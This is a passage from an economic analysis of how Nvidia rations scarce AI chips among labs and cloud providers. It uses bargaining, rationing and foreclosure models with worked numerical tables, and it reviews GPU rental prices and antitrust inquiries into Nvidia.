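Rising costs can have the same effect. A lab that already has many chips may have used up its best sites and cheapest power. Eső, Nocke and White (2007), in *Competition for Scarce Resources*, studied identical firms whose costs rise with output and who compete for a limited input. When the input is scarce enough, the firms end up equal in size. When it is more plentiful, one firm buys more than it can use efficiently and leaves some idle, which restrains its competitors and keeps the market price up. This happens even with very many firms. The paper's examples of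 hoarding include De Beers buying up uncut diamonds, and British petrol companies buying filling stations and pouring concrete into their tanks.

In their model, each unit of input goes to the firm that values it most, but Nvidia's queue doesn't allocate chips that way. The model still suggests that a fairly even distribution of chips could result from the shortage. If so, a large buyer might start hoarding chips after supply improves, when a regulator would least expect it.

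The scale needed for training could instead give a seller a reason to concentrate supply. If training a frontier model takes 200,000 chips in one place, two labs with 100,000 each may produce less of value than a single lab with all of them.

The assumption that limited capacity constrains sales fits Nvidia well. At its current margin, an extra $100 of sales leaves about $75 after production costs, and Nvidia doesn't need to cut its price to make the sale because other buyers are waiting. It has also been committing hundreds of billions of dollars to future supplies, which would be odd for a company trying to restrict output. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter to January, 12 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). But the quarter contains an extra week, according to secwatch.observer,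 so weekly revenue would rise by only about 4 percent.

### Bargaining with several buyers

A shortage removes Nvidia's gain from excluding labs, but that alone would leave it indifferent between one buyer and many. Bargaining gives it a reason to prefer many. In the examples so far, the buyer can only accept or refuse the seller's offer, but a company the size of Microsoft can negotiate.

Economists often assume that a buyer and a seller split the value their deal adds, taking the seller's other deals as given. Suppose serving two equal buyers creates a total value of 100, and serving only one creates 80. Each buyer then adds 20 and takes half of that, or 10, which leaves the seller with 80. If the two buyers merged, the seller would have nothing without the merged buyer, which would therefore take half of the full 100, or 50.

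The 80 matters a great deal in this example:

| Value left after losing one buyer | Each of two buyers takes | Seller keeps with two buyers | Seller keeps with one merged buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 80 | 50 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 35 | 30 | 50 |

Selling to several buyers rather than one helps the seller only when the last buyer adds less than its share of the total surplus, that is, when the surplus function is concave. Chipty and Snyder (1999), in *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining*, state that merging improves the buyers' bargaining position if the function is concave and worsens it if the function is convex, meaning that later buyers add more.

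Normann, Ruffle and Snyder (2021), in *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?*, tested this with 72 people at Royal Holloway, University of London. In each market, a seller could supply four units to one large buyer, who wanted two, and two small buyers, who wanted one each. In some rounds, the four units cost the seller 0, 5, 15 and 60 to produce. A small buyer should then offer 60, the full cost of the last unit. The large buyer should offer 37.5 per unit, the average cost of the last two.

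Large buyers offered 12 percent less than small buyers on average, while theory predicted 37.5 percent less. In rounds where costs stayed constant or fell as output rose, buyers of both sizes offered almost the same price. The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction of the effect more than its predicted size.

Unlike the sellers in the experiment, Nvidia can't serve everyone, which further weakens most of its customers' bargaining positions. In the earlier example for next year, customers want 200 units of equipment and Nvidia can deliver 175. If a customer that wants 20 leaves, the others still want 180, and Nvidia sells everything it makes. If a customer that wants 60 leaves, the others want only 140, and Nvidia sells 35 fewer units. A buyer's departure therefore reduces Nvidia's sales only if that buyer wants more than the 25 units Nvidia can't supply, or an eighth of total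 demand.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 only Microsoft, at 21 percent, was well above that line, and Meta was just over it. If orders next year followed the same shares and Microsoft stopped buying entirely, Nvidia would lose about a tenth of its sales. If the five hyperscalers bought as a single company, with about 55 percent of demand, Nvidia would lose almost half its sales if that company left. Past revenue shares are an imperfect guide to future orders, but the comparison shows why Nvidia would not want its customers to combine.

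Size has a disadvantage for the buyer too. *Buyer power and mutual dependency in a model of negotiations* points out that a large buyer who leaves one seller must find a lot of extra supply elsewhere, which is harder than replacing a small order if other sellers' costs rise as they expand. Microsoft would struggle to replace its Nvidia orders while competing chip designers are short of memory. Large buyers and Nvidia may therefore depend on each other, with neither in a clearly stronger position.

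### Buyers who can make their own chips

A large buyer can also design its own chip. *The Welfare Effects of Third-Degree Price Discrimination* (Katz, 1987) studies a monopolist whose customers differ in their ability to supply themselves. *The Welfare Effects of Third Degree Price Discrimination In Intermediate Good Markets* (O'Brien, 2002) extends the model and explains that a large chain store has an advantage over an independent shop because it can spread the fixed cost of self-supply over more sales.

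Suppose, purely for illustration, that designing a custom chip costs $2 billion and that each custom chip saves $10,000 compared with buying from Nvidia. The design pays for itself only if

$2 billion ÷ $10,000 = 200,000 chips.

A single buyer that needs 600,000 chips would save $6 billion by using a custom design, or $4 billion after paying the $2 billion design cost. To keep that buyer, Nvidia would have to offer discounts worth about $4 billion, or roughly $6,700 per chip. If the same demand were split among four buyers that need 150,000 chips each, a custom design would save each of them only $1.5 billion, which is less than it costs. None could credibly threaten to leave, so on this account Nvidia need not offer any of them a discount.

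Dividing demand delays custom chips but does not prevent them. A single buyer can justify designing a custom chip once total demand reaches 200,000 chips, while four equal buyers can each do so only once it reaches 800,000, which takes two more doublings. If demand doubles every year, as Nvidia's data center revenue roughly did over the past year, the delay would be about two years.

If Nvidia cut its price by $5,000 per chip, the saving would shrink and the threshold would rise to 400,000, but Nvidia would give up that money on every sale. Spreading demand can protect its margin without a price cut. However, buyers may be unable to bluff. O'Brien treats self-supply as an outside option, which changes the negotiated price only if it would leave the buyer better off than the deal it could otherwise get.

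This model describes Nvidia's long-term interests better than it describes its present relationship with Google or Amazon. Both companies have already paid to develop their own accelerators, and sending more Nvidia chips to neoclouds cannot reverse that. But it can limit how many customers rent those accelerators, and therefore how much revenue is available to fund the next design. The strategy should work best against buyers that have not yet committed to designing their own chips.

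The model also assumes that each buyer pays to develop its own chip. Broadcom's plan to sell Google's TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic weakens that assumption. If four buyers that each need 150,000 chips can share one design, their combined demand of 600,000 is well above the threshold. Nvidia then gains little from keeping the buyers separate.

### The buyers' own markup

Nvidia sells through cloud providers, which add their own profit margin to the price labs pay for computing power. If a supplier and its customer both charge well above cost, which economists call double marginalization, the final price can be higher than a single monopolist would choose.

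This example uses the earlier model, in which P = 1 − Q, with no limit on output and a simple price per chip. The buyers can be clouds or labs. A single buyer facing a chip price of w adds its own markup, so it sells (1 − w)/2 units. The seller's best price is then 1/2, and the buyer takes only 1/4 of a unit and resells it at 3/4. The seller earns 1/8 and the buyer 1/16, for a total of 3/16. They could have earned a total of 1/4 by setting one price together.

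Competition reduces the buyers' markup. With two buyers and the same chip price, sales rise to 1/3, and the seller earns 1/6. With n buyers it earns n/(n + 1) × 1/4, which approaches the full monopoly profit as n grows. This is the reverse of what happens under secret deals:

| Number of buyers | Seller's profit from secret deals | Seller's profit from one price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
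| 2 | 0.222 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.227 |

So whether an unconstrained monopolist wants many competing buyers depends on the form of the contract. Part of Nvidia's business is probably closer to the right-hand column, since Huang describes a fixed quoted price, and part is probably closer to the middle column, since Nvidia negotiates financing individually.

The operating margins that Tang reports suggest that the markup argument has some practical importance. With those margins, a service that costs $100 to run would sell for $125 at a neocloud and for $154 to $167 at a hyperscaler. If both providers had the same costs, a lab would pay about a fifth to a quarter less at the neocloud, leaving it more money for additional chips. However, the neocloud has to cover high interest payments out of its margin, so it may not be able to keep its prices that low.

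For now, a cloud provider's markup has little effect on how many chips Nvidia sells, because other customers are ready to buy any chips the provider doesn't. If supply caught up with demand, the markup would reduce Nvidia's sales. By then it would be too late to create competing cloud providers from nothing, which may be why a supplier would support them during a shortage. Rivalry among the labs may also increase spending on chips, but that is a separate motive.

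### Reassuring customers with a second source

Before placing an order, buyers sometimes worry about depending on a single supplier. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) showed that a monopolist can benefit from inviting competition to ease this fear. Computer makers that relied on Intel's processors had similar worries.

Suppose a lab must spend 30 to adapt its software to a new kind of chip, after which the chips will be worth 100 to it. Once the lab has spent the money, a monopolist can charge 100. The lab would then lose 30, so it never starts. If the monopolist arranges for another company to offer compatible chips at 60, it cannot charge more than that itself. The lab now expects to gain 10 and goes ahead. The monopolist gives up the chance to charge 100, but it gains customers who would otherwise have stayed away. Farrell and Gallini find that committing to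 competition in this way helps the seller when setup costs are large, but that the seller can usually earn as much without it when they are small.

Labs face setup costs with Nvidia because much of their software relies on CUDA. Selling to many clouds protects part of that investment. If Microsoft raises the rent on its Nvidia chips, a lab can move to CoreWeave or Oracle without rewriting its programs for a different accelerator. Labs therefore have more reason to adopt Nvidia's chips because, as Huang points out, they run in every cloud.

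But those clouds all buy from Nvidia. They can protect a lab from a single cloud provider that charges too much, though not from an increase in the price of Nvidia's chips. That would take a second source of compatible accelerators that Nvidia does not control. Custom chips offer some of that protection, though using them requires adapting software, and they are also the competition that Nvidia has most reason to delay.

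## Why ration chips by queue instead of selling to the highest bidder?

Nvidia keeps to a quoted price while orders exceed output, so it seems to charge the buyers at the front of the queue less than they would be willing to pay. Its reasons for selling to many buyers do not explain this, because it could still sell to many while raising the price until those who value the chips least dropped out.

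### How much money does Nvidia give up?

Rental prices offer a rough measure, because a company that buys accelerators at Nvidia's price can rent them out for whatever the market will pay. In June 2026 SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs to Google. Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, which also covers other processors, memory and related components. A month has about 730 hours, so the price is

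$920 million ÷ 110,000 ÷ 730 = $11.46 per GPU-hour.

Anthropic pays less per GPU than Google does. Its contracts with SpaceX cost $1.25 billion a month, according to an earlier filing quoted by Willison (2026). Constellation Research puts the number of GPUs at more than 222,000, so Anthropic pays at most $7.71 per GPU per hour. Google may be getting newer chips, and it needed them quickly. It called the deal "bridge capacity" for surging demand, according to The Next Web. Google also owns roughly 5 percent of SpaceX, The Edge Singapore reports, but that stake is too small to explain a price about 50 percent higher than Anthropic's.

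When SpaceX announced the contract, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that it is less firm than the $30 billion in the headlines suggests. After December 2026 either side can leave on 90 days' notice. If Google gave notice on 1 January, it would have paid for about six months at the full rate, or $5.5 billion. Customers usually pay more per hour for that kind of flexibility. Even so, Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, reports that Google was paying the full fee by late November and that, according to Musk, it wanted more compute.

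Google's price is not far from the wider market. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives hourly prices of $9.52 and $10.85 for two Blackwell chips. Such figures depend on how prices are measured. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the median advertised price at $3.53, almost 30 percent above the actual transaction price.

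To compare these rents with what Nvidia charges, suppose Google's 110,000 GPUs draw 200 megawatts. (The Edge Singapore estimates "well over 100 megawatts", and a lower figure would make the rent per gigawatt higher.) Google then pays about $55 billion a year per gigawatt. Huang puts the full cost of building a gigawatt at $60 billion, including $40 billion for Nvidia. Even if the rent halved every year as newer chips appeared, it would eventually total $110 billion. After construction, that leaves $50 billion per gigawatt for electricity, staff, interest and profit, and some of this could go toward paying Nvidia a higher price.

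This estimate is probably too high for Nvidia's output as a whole, because it relies on the rent one impatient customer pays for chips that are already running, and part of that rent pays for scarce sites and power. The size of the shortage gives a second estimate. Nvidia expects to meet about seven eighths of demand next year. If a 1 percent price increase reduced orders by 1 percent, an increase of about 14 percent would clear the market. If buyers were half as sensitive, the increase would have to be about 31 percent. On expected revenue of roughly $740 billion, Nvidia would be giving up between $100 billion and $230 billion in a year.

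Much of that money goes to the owners of the chips, who may not be the labs that use them. SpaceX, for example, bought its GPUs from Nvidia and rents them to Google and Anthropic at market rates. When Nvidia keeps its prices low, a lab that rents chips benefits only if competition forces its cloud provider to pass on the saving, and cloud providers face little such pressure in a shortage. The rental market can also move chips to the highest bidder, in which case the chips' owners keep the difference instead of Nvidia.

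### Buyers who must build before they buy

Buyers of AI chips have to spend a lot of money before the chips arrive. By Huang's figures, a one-gigawatt data center needs about $20 billion of land, power, buildings and other equipment in addition to what it buys from Nvidia. Like the lab that must adapt its software to a new chip, these buyers risk a price increase after they have spent the money, and those who fear one will build less.

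*An Equilibrium Theory of Rationing* (Gilbert and Klemperer, 2000) showed that a seller facing such buyers can earn more from a fixed price that leaves some orders unfilled than from prices that always clear the market. Rationing wastes some value because a unit sometimes goes to a customer who values it less. But it leaves more of the gain to lower-value customers, who might otherwise decide not to invest.

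In a hypothetical example, a seller has four units in a good year and two in a bad year, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. A large buyer has already built its site and wants three units, each worth 102 to it. A small buyer wants one unit, worth 100 to it, but must spend 10 on a site before it knows which kind of year it will be.

If prices always clear the market, the large buyer gets both units in a bad year, at 102 each. The small buyer gets a unit only in a good year, so the price then has to fall to 80 for it to recover its 10 on average. The seller gives that discount on all four units, including the three that go to the large buyer. With a fixed price of 90 and one unit for each buyer in a bad year, the small buyer gains 10 every year, and the seller gives a smaller discount:

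| Policy | Good year | Bad year | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell only to the large buyer | 3 × 102 = 306 | 2 × 102 = 204 | 255 |
| Market-clearing prices | 4 × 80 = 320 | 2 × 102 = 204 | 262 |
| Fixed price with rationing | 4 × 90 = 360 | 2 × 90 = 180 | 270 |

The result depends on how the seller divides the two units in a bad year. If it divided them in proportion to orders, the small buyer would get only half a unit. The fixed price would then have to fall to about 87, and average revenue would drop to 260, slightly less than market-clearing prices would bring in. A low price does little to encourage small buyers if large ones get most of the scarce chips.

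The theory fits neoclouds better than hyperscalers. A hyperscaler with its own chips and customers would probably build anyway, and it can install a different accelerator if Nvidia charges too much. A neocloud that has borrowed to build for Nvidia's equipment has fewer choices. Even for neoclouds the fit is imperfect, because the theory requires the seller to commit to a price before the buyer invests. Huang promises to honor a price once Nvidia has quoted it, but a company choosing land today may have no quote for chips it will install in three years, so it has to trust Nvidia to leave it some profit.

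### Reputation, politics and payment in other forms

Huang's explanation is about trust. He told Patel that selling to the highest bidder is bad business practice, and that while other chip companies raise prices when demand is high, he would rather be dependable. He described a similar relationship with TSMC, saying the two companies have worked together for almost 30 years without a legal contract and that each sometimes gets the better deal. Nvidia has a lot to lose if that changes, and auctioning its chips would give TSMC good reason to ask for a share of the proceeds.

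A reputation for dependability explains why Nvidia would honor an old quote when demand rises, but not why it prices new orders too low to clear the market. Nvidia could announce much higher prices for next year and still keep its word on every existing order. Better explanations for the low prices are that Nvidia needs buyers to keep investing and that higher prices might make custom chips worthwhile sooner.

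Sellers in other industries also ration, often favoring customers they know. *The Theory of Allocation and Its Implications for Marketing and Industrial Structure* (1991) describes industries in which sellers refuse new customers and put established ones on quotas. Nvidia's recent sales, by contrast, have grown fastest outside the hyperscalers, its largest established customers.

Political caution may also explain the queue, but this is harder to show. Huang told Patel that Nvidia makes sure US labs are the first to hear about its technology and have the first chance to buy it. He had reason to stress this because he was defending Nvidia's wish to sell chips in China. The promise is hard to reconcile with a strict first-come rule, and it would be even harder to keep in an open auction, where a foreign buyer could bid more. An auction would also show the public how much Nvidia earns from the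 shortage. US antitrust law generally allows a company that gained its position lawfully to charge a high price, so an auction's legal risks may be smaller than its political ones.

Nvidia might instead recover the money it gives up by charging less than customers would pay, for example by taking shares in those customers. But a minority stake can recover only a small part of it. If a neocloud pays $100 for equipment worth $150 to it, a 10 percent stake returns $5 of the $50 gain to Nvidia. Nvidia could gain more from loyalty, such as the near-exclusive use of its equipment at OpenAI's site in Ohio.

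An auction would also work against the neoclouds that Nvidia supports. If a rack will earn $30 a year for four years, a buyer that borrows at 5 percent can pay up to $106 for it today, while one that borrows at 15 percent, roughly what investors have demanded from CoreWeave, can pay only $86. The first buyer would win the auction even if both would use the rack equally well. Hyperscalers borrow at the lowest rates and have the most advanced chip programs, so Nvidia would be selling more of its output to the customers most able to replace its chips with their own. This is probably a stronger reason to avoid an auction than any share of the profits Nvidia gets back through its investments.

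### What buyers do when they expect a shortage

When a seller rations supply, buyers adjust their orders to the allocation rule. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, called one version of this the rationing game. Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order ask for more than they need, and the extra orders disappear when supply recovers.

Suppose Nvidia has 100 chips, and buyers A and B need 80 each. If it divides the chips in proportion to orders and both buyers are honest, each gets 50. If A orders 160 instead, it gets two thirds of the chips:

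A: 100 × 160 ÷ (160 + 80) = 67

B: 100 × 80 ÷ (160 + 80) = 33

A could order 320 chips to get all 80 it needs, leaving B with 20. B has the same incentive. If both order 160, each gets 50 again, but Nvidia now sees orders for 320 chips when the buyers need only 160.

An equal cap removes this incentive. Nvidia would offer each buyer up to 50 chips and share out any that a buyer did not want, so A would get 50 whether it ordered 80 or 160. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) shows that no rule that makes honest orders the best choice also maximizes the buyers' total profit. The equal cap, for example, gives A and B 50 chips each even if A could earn far more from 30 of B's chips than B could. The paper also shows that a rule that rewards exaggeration can lead the supplier to build more capacity.

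Under first in, first out, A gets 80 chips if it orders first, and B gets the remaining 20. A can get what it needs without exaggerating, but it has to order early, perhaps before it knows how many chips it can use. It may still order 100 if it can rent out the extra 20 or wants to keep them from B.

| Rule | A gets | B gets | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, both honest | 50 | 50 | Neither |
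| Proportional, A orders 160 | 67 | 33 | The buyer who exaggerates more |
| Equal cap | 50 | 50 | Buyers with small needs |
| First in, first out, A orders first | 80 | 20 | The early buyer |
| Highest bidder, A bids more | 80 | 20 | The buyer with more or cheaper money |

Buyers have less reason to exaggerate if they must pay for everything they order. If A ordered 160 chips and supply unexpectedly rose to 240, it would have to pay for 80 chips it did not need, which is a serious risk in an ordinary market. But at rents as high as Google pays, A could rent the extra chips to a competitor at a profit, so the shortage makes excessive orders safer.

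Customers can inflate forecasts more easily than purchase orders because forecasts cost them nothing. Nvidia plans its own supplies around these forecasts, and its commitments have reached $390 billion, so an error could be expensive. If customers have overstated next year's needs by one seventh, a forecast of 200 means true demand of 175, and Nvidia's expected growth would cover all of it. Today's rents show that the present shortage is real, but they are much weaker evidence about 2028.

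Nvidia partly protects itself against inflated forecasts by serving buyers whose data centers are ready, since a buyer can't fake a building with a grid connection. This practice also helps those who could afford to build early, so a queue still favors wealthier buyers, although less directly than an auction does.

A more formal system could let buyers choose their place in the queue and pay accordingly. Wilson (1989), in *Efficient and Competitive Rationing*, found that contracts giving each customer a priority can achieve most of the efficiency of a market whose price changes constantly. A lab with an urgent training run could pay more for early delivery, while one with flexible plans could pay less and wait. Nvidia says it does not sell priority this way, but a buyer can still improve its position by committing to an order sooner, at the risk that its plans will change.

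Good information helps a buyer under every allocation rule. Under proportional rationing, it helps the buyer guess how much others will exaggerate their orders, and in a queue, it helps the buyer order before them. Nvidia reduces this advantage by announcing its chips in advance. Huang told Patel, for example, that Vera Rubin Ultra would follow in 2027 and a generation called Feynman in 2028. But a buyer that prepares its forecast with Nvidia may learn that supply is about to tighten before a start-up has reason to order.

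An equal cap has a different weakness, which is that a large company can get around it by getting chips through more than one buyer. If Microsoft, CoreWeave and a start-up each received a third of the supply, and CoreWeave rented its third to Microsoft, Microsoft could use two thirds. To enforce a cap on how much computing power any one company controls, Nvidia would need to know who rents its chips as well as who buys them.

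## When would the supplier favour some labs and shut out others?

Under Huang's rule, Nvidia treats a lab it partly owns like any other. Nvidia might still gain by breaking the rule and refusing to supply a lab. The gain depends on how much Nvidia owns of a competing lab, whether other buyers are waiting, and how the refused lab responds.

### Raising a rival's costs

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out that a company can profit by raising its competitors' costs. This can pay off immediately, because the competitors sell less and the market price goes up. Predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until a competitor gives up, loses money at once and may never pay off.

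Suppose labs A and B sell the same service, and the price, net of chip costs, is 90 − Q when they sell Q units in total. If each chooses its most profitable output given the other's, each sells 30 units at a price of 30 and earns 900. If the chip supplier then makes B wait, and the delay costs B 15 per unit, B cuts its output to 20, A expands to 35, and the price rises to 35. A's profit grows to 1,225 and B's falls to 400.

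A has gained 325, but the two labs now need only 55 chips instead of 60. If the supplier earns 30 on each chip and has chips to spare, it loses 150. In a shortage it loses nothing, because another customer buys the five chips at the same price.

| Supplier's share of A | Its part of A's gain | Net result with ample supply | Net result in a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −150 | 0 |
| 5% | 16 | −134 | +16 |
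| 100% | 325 | +175 | +325 |

A supplier that owned lab A outright would delay lab B whether or not chips were scarce, but one with a 5 percent stake in A would do so only in a shortage. This is the main reason to worry about Nvidia's investments now, even though they would give it little incentive to exclude anyone in normal times.

Nvidia does not own a frontier lab, but it is moving closer to the business. It is in talks to take over Reflection AI, an open-model developer it already backs, or to invest more in it, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

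SpaceX, which owns xAI, already supplies a competing lab, Anthropic. Shishene Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's study of AI partnerships, argues on the website ProMarket that this gives SpaceX insight into Anthropic's plans and leverage over it, since SpaceX could degrade the service or change the price at a critical moment. Jing also worries that SpaceX may compete less hard against a customer that pays it so well.

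So far SpaceX has chosen to sell. Google pays it much more per GPU than Anthropic does, so SpaceX might be able to replace Anthropic without losing revenue. It still signed the contract with Anthropic, which suggests that even a supplier with its own lab may see little to gain from denying chips to a competitor. Or xAI may just have been unable to use the chips well enough to justify keeping them.

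### What a minority stake is worth

Nvidia already controls the chips, so it can help a lab even as a small shareholder, which usually has little say in how a company is run.

Suppose that moving a batch of scarce chips from lab B to lab A shifts 100 of profit between them. Nvidia earns the same on the chips either way. What it gains as a shareholder is 100 times the difference between its two stakes:

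| Stake in A | Stake in B | Nvidia's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5 |
| 5% | 2% | 3 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 2% | 5% | −3 |

Nvidia's policy of investing in many labs weakens its motive to favor one of them. How much motive remains depends on the percentage it owns of each lab. The sums it has reportedly invested in OpenAI and Anthropic don't show this on their own, because the same money buys a larger share of a cheaper company. The policy also doesn't protect a lab in which Nvidia has no stake. If Nvidia held 5 percent of every established lab and nothing in a newcomer, it would still gain by moving chips from the newcomer to any of the others.

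Nvidia has to weigh this gain against the risk that the refused lab moves to rival chips. Suppose Nvidia would have earned 200 on the lab's later equipment purchases. If the refusal makes the lab 10 percentage points more likely to leave, the expected loss is 20, four times the gain from a 5 percent stake in the winner. Even an increase of 2.5 points would cancel the gain. Other labs may also notice the refusal and start adapting their software to other accelerators in case they are next.

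That loss would come only once supply caught up with demand, if at all. While other customers are waiting, Nvidia can replace a lab that leaves. Its behavior during the shortage therefore depends on how long it expects the shortage to last and how much it cares about the years after that.

Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's data center in Ohio may affect its incentives more than the shares it owns do. Once the whole $105 billion guarantee is in force, each percentage point increase in the chance of default would add up to $1.05 billion to Nvidia's expected losses. A 5 percent stake in a competing lab would offset that only if the lab's value rose by $21 billion. The guarantee therefore gives Nvidia a reason to keep OpenAI supplied, and perhaps to favour it over labs whose debts Nvidia has not backed.

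Jing thinks that being both a supplier and an investor could lead Nvidia to put the companies it owns shares in ahead of other customers, but writes that no public evidence suggests it has. Jing also claims that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require such favoritism. That claim is too strong, because US courts give directors wide discretion over how to run a business, and on the figures above favoritism could easily lose money. Jing discloses owning shares in Nvidia and Microsoft and having worked for three months for a company that sells GPUs.

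### Worse service instead of refusal

A supplier could hold a lab back without refusing its orders, by delivering late, sending fewer engineers, or sharing its own plans with the lab's competitors first. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models this kind of exclusion by companies such as OpenAI and Google, which let other businesses build applications on their AI models while selling applications of their own. Such a provider might give its competitors slower responses or fewer features.

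In the model, the provider gives its own application better service than its competitors' applications if

α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is what the provider gains from the difference in service. In it, α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the provider's service, m is the provider's profit on each sale of its own application, S is that application's market share, and s is each competitor's share. The right side is the access revenue the provider loses when competitors stay away. In it, p is the price competitors pay for access, ρ is the chance that a competitor enters the market, η is how strongly that chance depends on the service the competitor gets, and q is the quality of that service.

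A gap in service does not prove that the provider has made anyone's service worse. The term 1 − S in the square brackets reflects customers won by improving the provider's own application, and s reflects those won because a competitor's got worse. If the provider has 40 percent of the market and each competitor has 20 percent, these terms are 0.6 and 0.2, so three quarters of the gain comes from improving its own application. A regulator who banned any gap might leave everyone with a worse product.

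The model needs two changes to fit Nvidia. Nvidia receives only a fraction of a lab's profit, which shrinks the left side, but the shortage also shrinks the right side. In Besanson's model, a high access price protects competitors because the provider loses a lot of money with each one it drives away. Nvidia's high margins should protect labs in the same way when chips are plentiful, but not when customers are queuing, because Nvidia can then replace the lost sale.

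Besanson also considers providers that keep their most capable model for selected partners. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, only some organizations could use it, while everyone else could buy Claude Opus 4.7. Besanson argues that the advantage of exclusive access lasts longer than that of faster service, because competition among ordinary models does not erode it. Nvidia's equivalent would be to give some labs early access to a new generation of chips. A lab that has to wait a year for Vera Rubin cannot make up the difference with better service on its Blackwell chips.

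According to the paper, this practice would split customers into two separate groups instead of spreading them out along a range. An investigator could look for the same pattern in the delivery dates of new Nvidia systems. Finding it would not prove that Nvidia was favouring some labs, because Nvidia first serves buyers whose data centers are finished, and those buyers would form a group of their own.

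### Punishing customers who buy elsewhere

Nvidia has a stronger motive to threaten customers who buy rival chips than to shut out a lab. Shutting out a lab helps the other labs, and Nvidia gets only a small part of their gain. Nvidia gets all of the gain from keeping a customer away from other chip designers, because that protects its own business.

A shortage makes such a threat effective and lets Nvidia carry it out without losing sales. Suppose a lab wants 100 chips and Nvidia can give it 70. AMD, another designer of accelerators, offers 20 more that work equally well. If Nvidia cuts the allocation of anyone who buys from AMD to 40, the lab can have 70 chips from Nvidia alone or 60 from both, so it turns AMD down. If the lab did buy from AMD, Nvidia would sell the 30 chips it withheld to someone else. AMD would have to offer more than 30 chips at once to win the lab's business, which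 a smaller supplier short of memory may be unable to do.

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that US antitrust officials were concerned that Nvidia penalized buyers who did not use its chips exclusively. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit and customers can choose whatever suits them best. According to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of a Reuters story from October 2026, officials are asking whether Nvidia offered customers larger chip allocations if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Groq is a chip start-up whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025.

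Such a condition would make commercial sense for a company that keeps its prices below what the market would bear. Posner's copier company had nothing to gain from making buyers take its ink too, because it already charged the most profitable price for the machine, but Nvidia apparently charges less than that. If a rack costs $100 and is worth $130 to the buyer, Nvidia can also make the buyer take networking gear for $40 that sells elsewhere for $25. The buyer still comes out $15 ahead, and Nvidia collects an extra $15 without raising the price of the rack. It also takes a sale from a competing maker of networking gear.

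Thousands of accelerators have to work as one machine, and Nvidia designs its networking for that purpose, so many customers would buy the two together even without pressure. The important question is whether Nvidia would have supplied fewer accelerators to a customer that didn't want the networking.

Some public evidence counts against the idea that Nvidia harshly penalises customers for turning to other chips. Nvidia shipped Vera Rubin early to Google and has invested in two labs that are designing their own chips, and AMD has signed deals worth billions of dollars with several labs and cloud companies. But these are some of the largest buyers in the industry. A threat would work best on a neocloud that depends on Nvidia for both chips and credit, and such a company has little reason to complain in public.

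Nvidia can also reward loyalty through its financing, as it did with the guarantee for the Ohio site. Cloud companies have made similar arrangements with labs. According to Jing, the Federal Trade Commission's report on AI partnerships found that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic were in effect tied to the labs' promises to spend money on their investors' clouds. Smaller cloud providers that couldn't afford to match these investments then found it harder to win the labs' business, even if their service was as good.

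The Commission was studying the industry and did not rule that any company had broken the law. The commitments were also less permanent than they looked, since OpenAI threatened to complain to antitrust authorities about the restrictions on its cloud spending and later signed a cloud deal with Amazon.

### The investigations of Nvidia

Accusations that Nvidia picks winners are easy to find. In a letter to the company about the Groq deal, the US senators Warren and Blumenthal wrote that it "effectively controls which companies can compete in AI." That is a political allegation, and it goes further than anything an antitrust authority has established. The official cases are at different stages:

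| Authority | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Sales practices, stakes and acquisitions | Inquiry under way |
| US Justice Department | Groq license and hiring | Formal request for information |
| US Justice Department | Purchase of Hugging Face | Questions before the deal closes |
| French competition authority | Conduct in AI chips | Near its end in July 2026, no date for a ruling |
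| Chinese market regulator | Compliance with conditions on the Mellanox deal | Preliminary finding of a violation, September 2025 |

The Justice Department's main inquiry began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. Stan reports that it covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. 鲍 adds that officials have looked at Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, whose software helps customers use accelerators more efficiently, and SchedMD, whose software assigns jobs to machines in large computing clusters. The inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may never lead to a lawsuit.

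Nvidia paid about $20 billion to license Groq's chip technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and several other executives, but it did not buy the company. Justice Department officials are investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). They could seek fines, but are unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal. Groq still exists as a company and may offer the same technology to others, because the license is non-exclusive. An Nvidia spokesperson called the deal an example of the American system "working as designed to promote innovation," which doesn't explain why Nvidia chose a license over a purchase.

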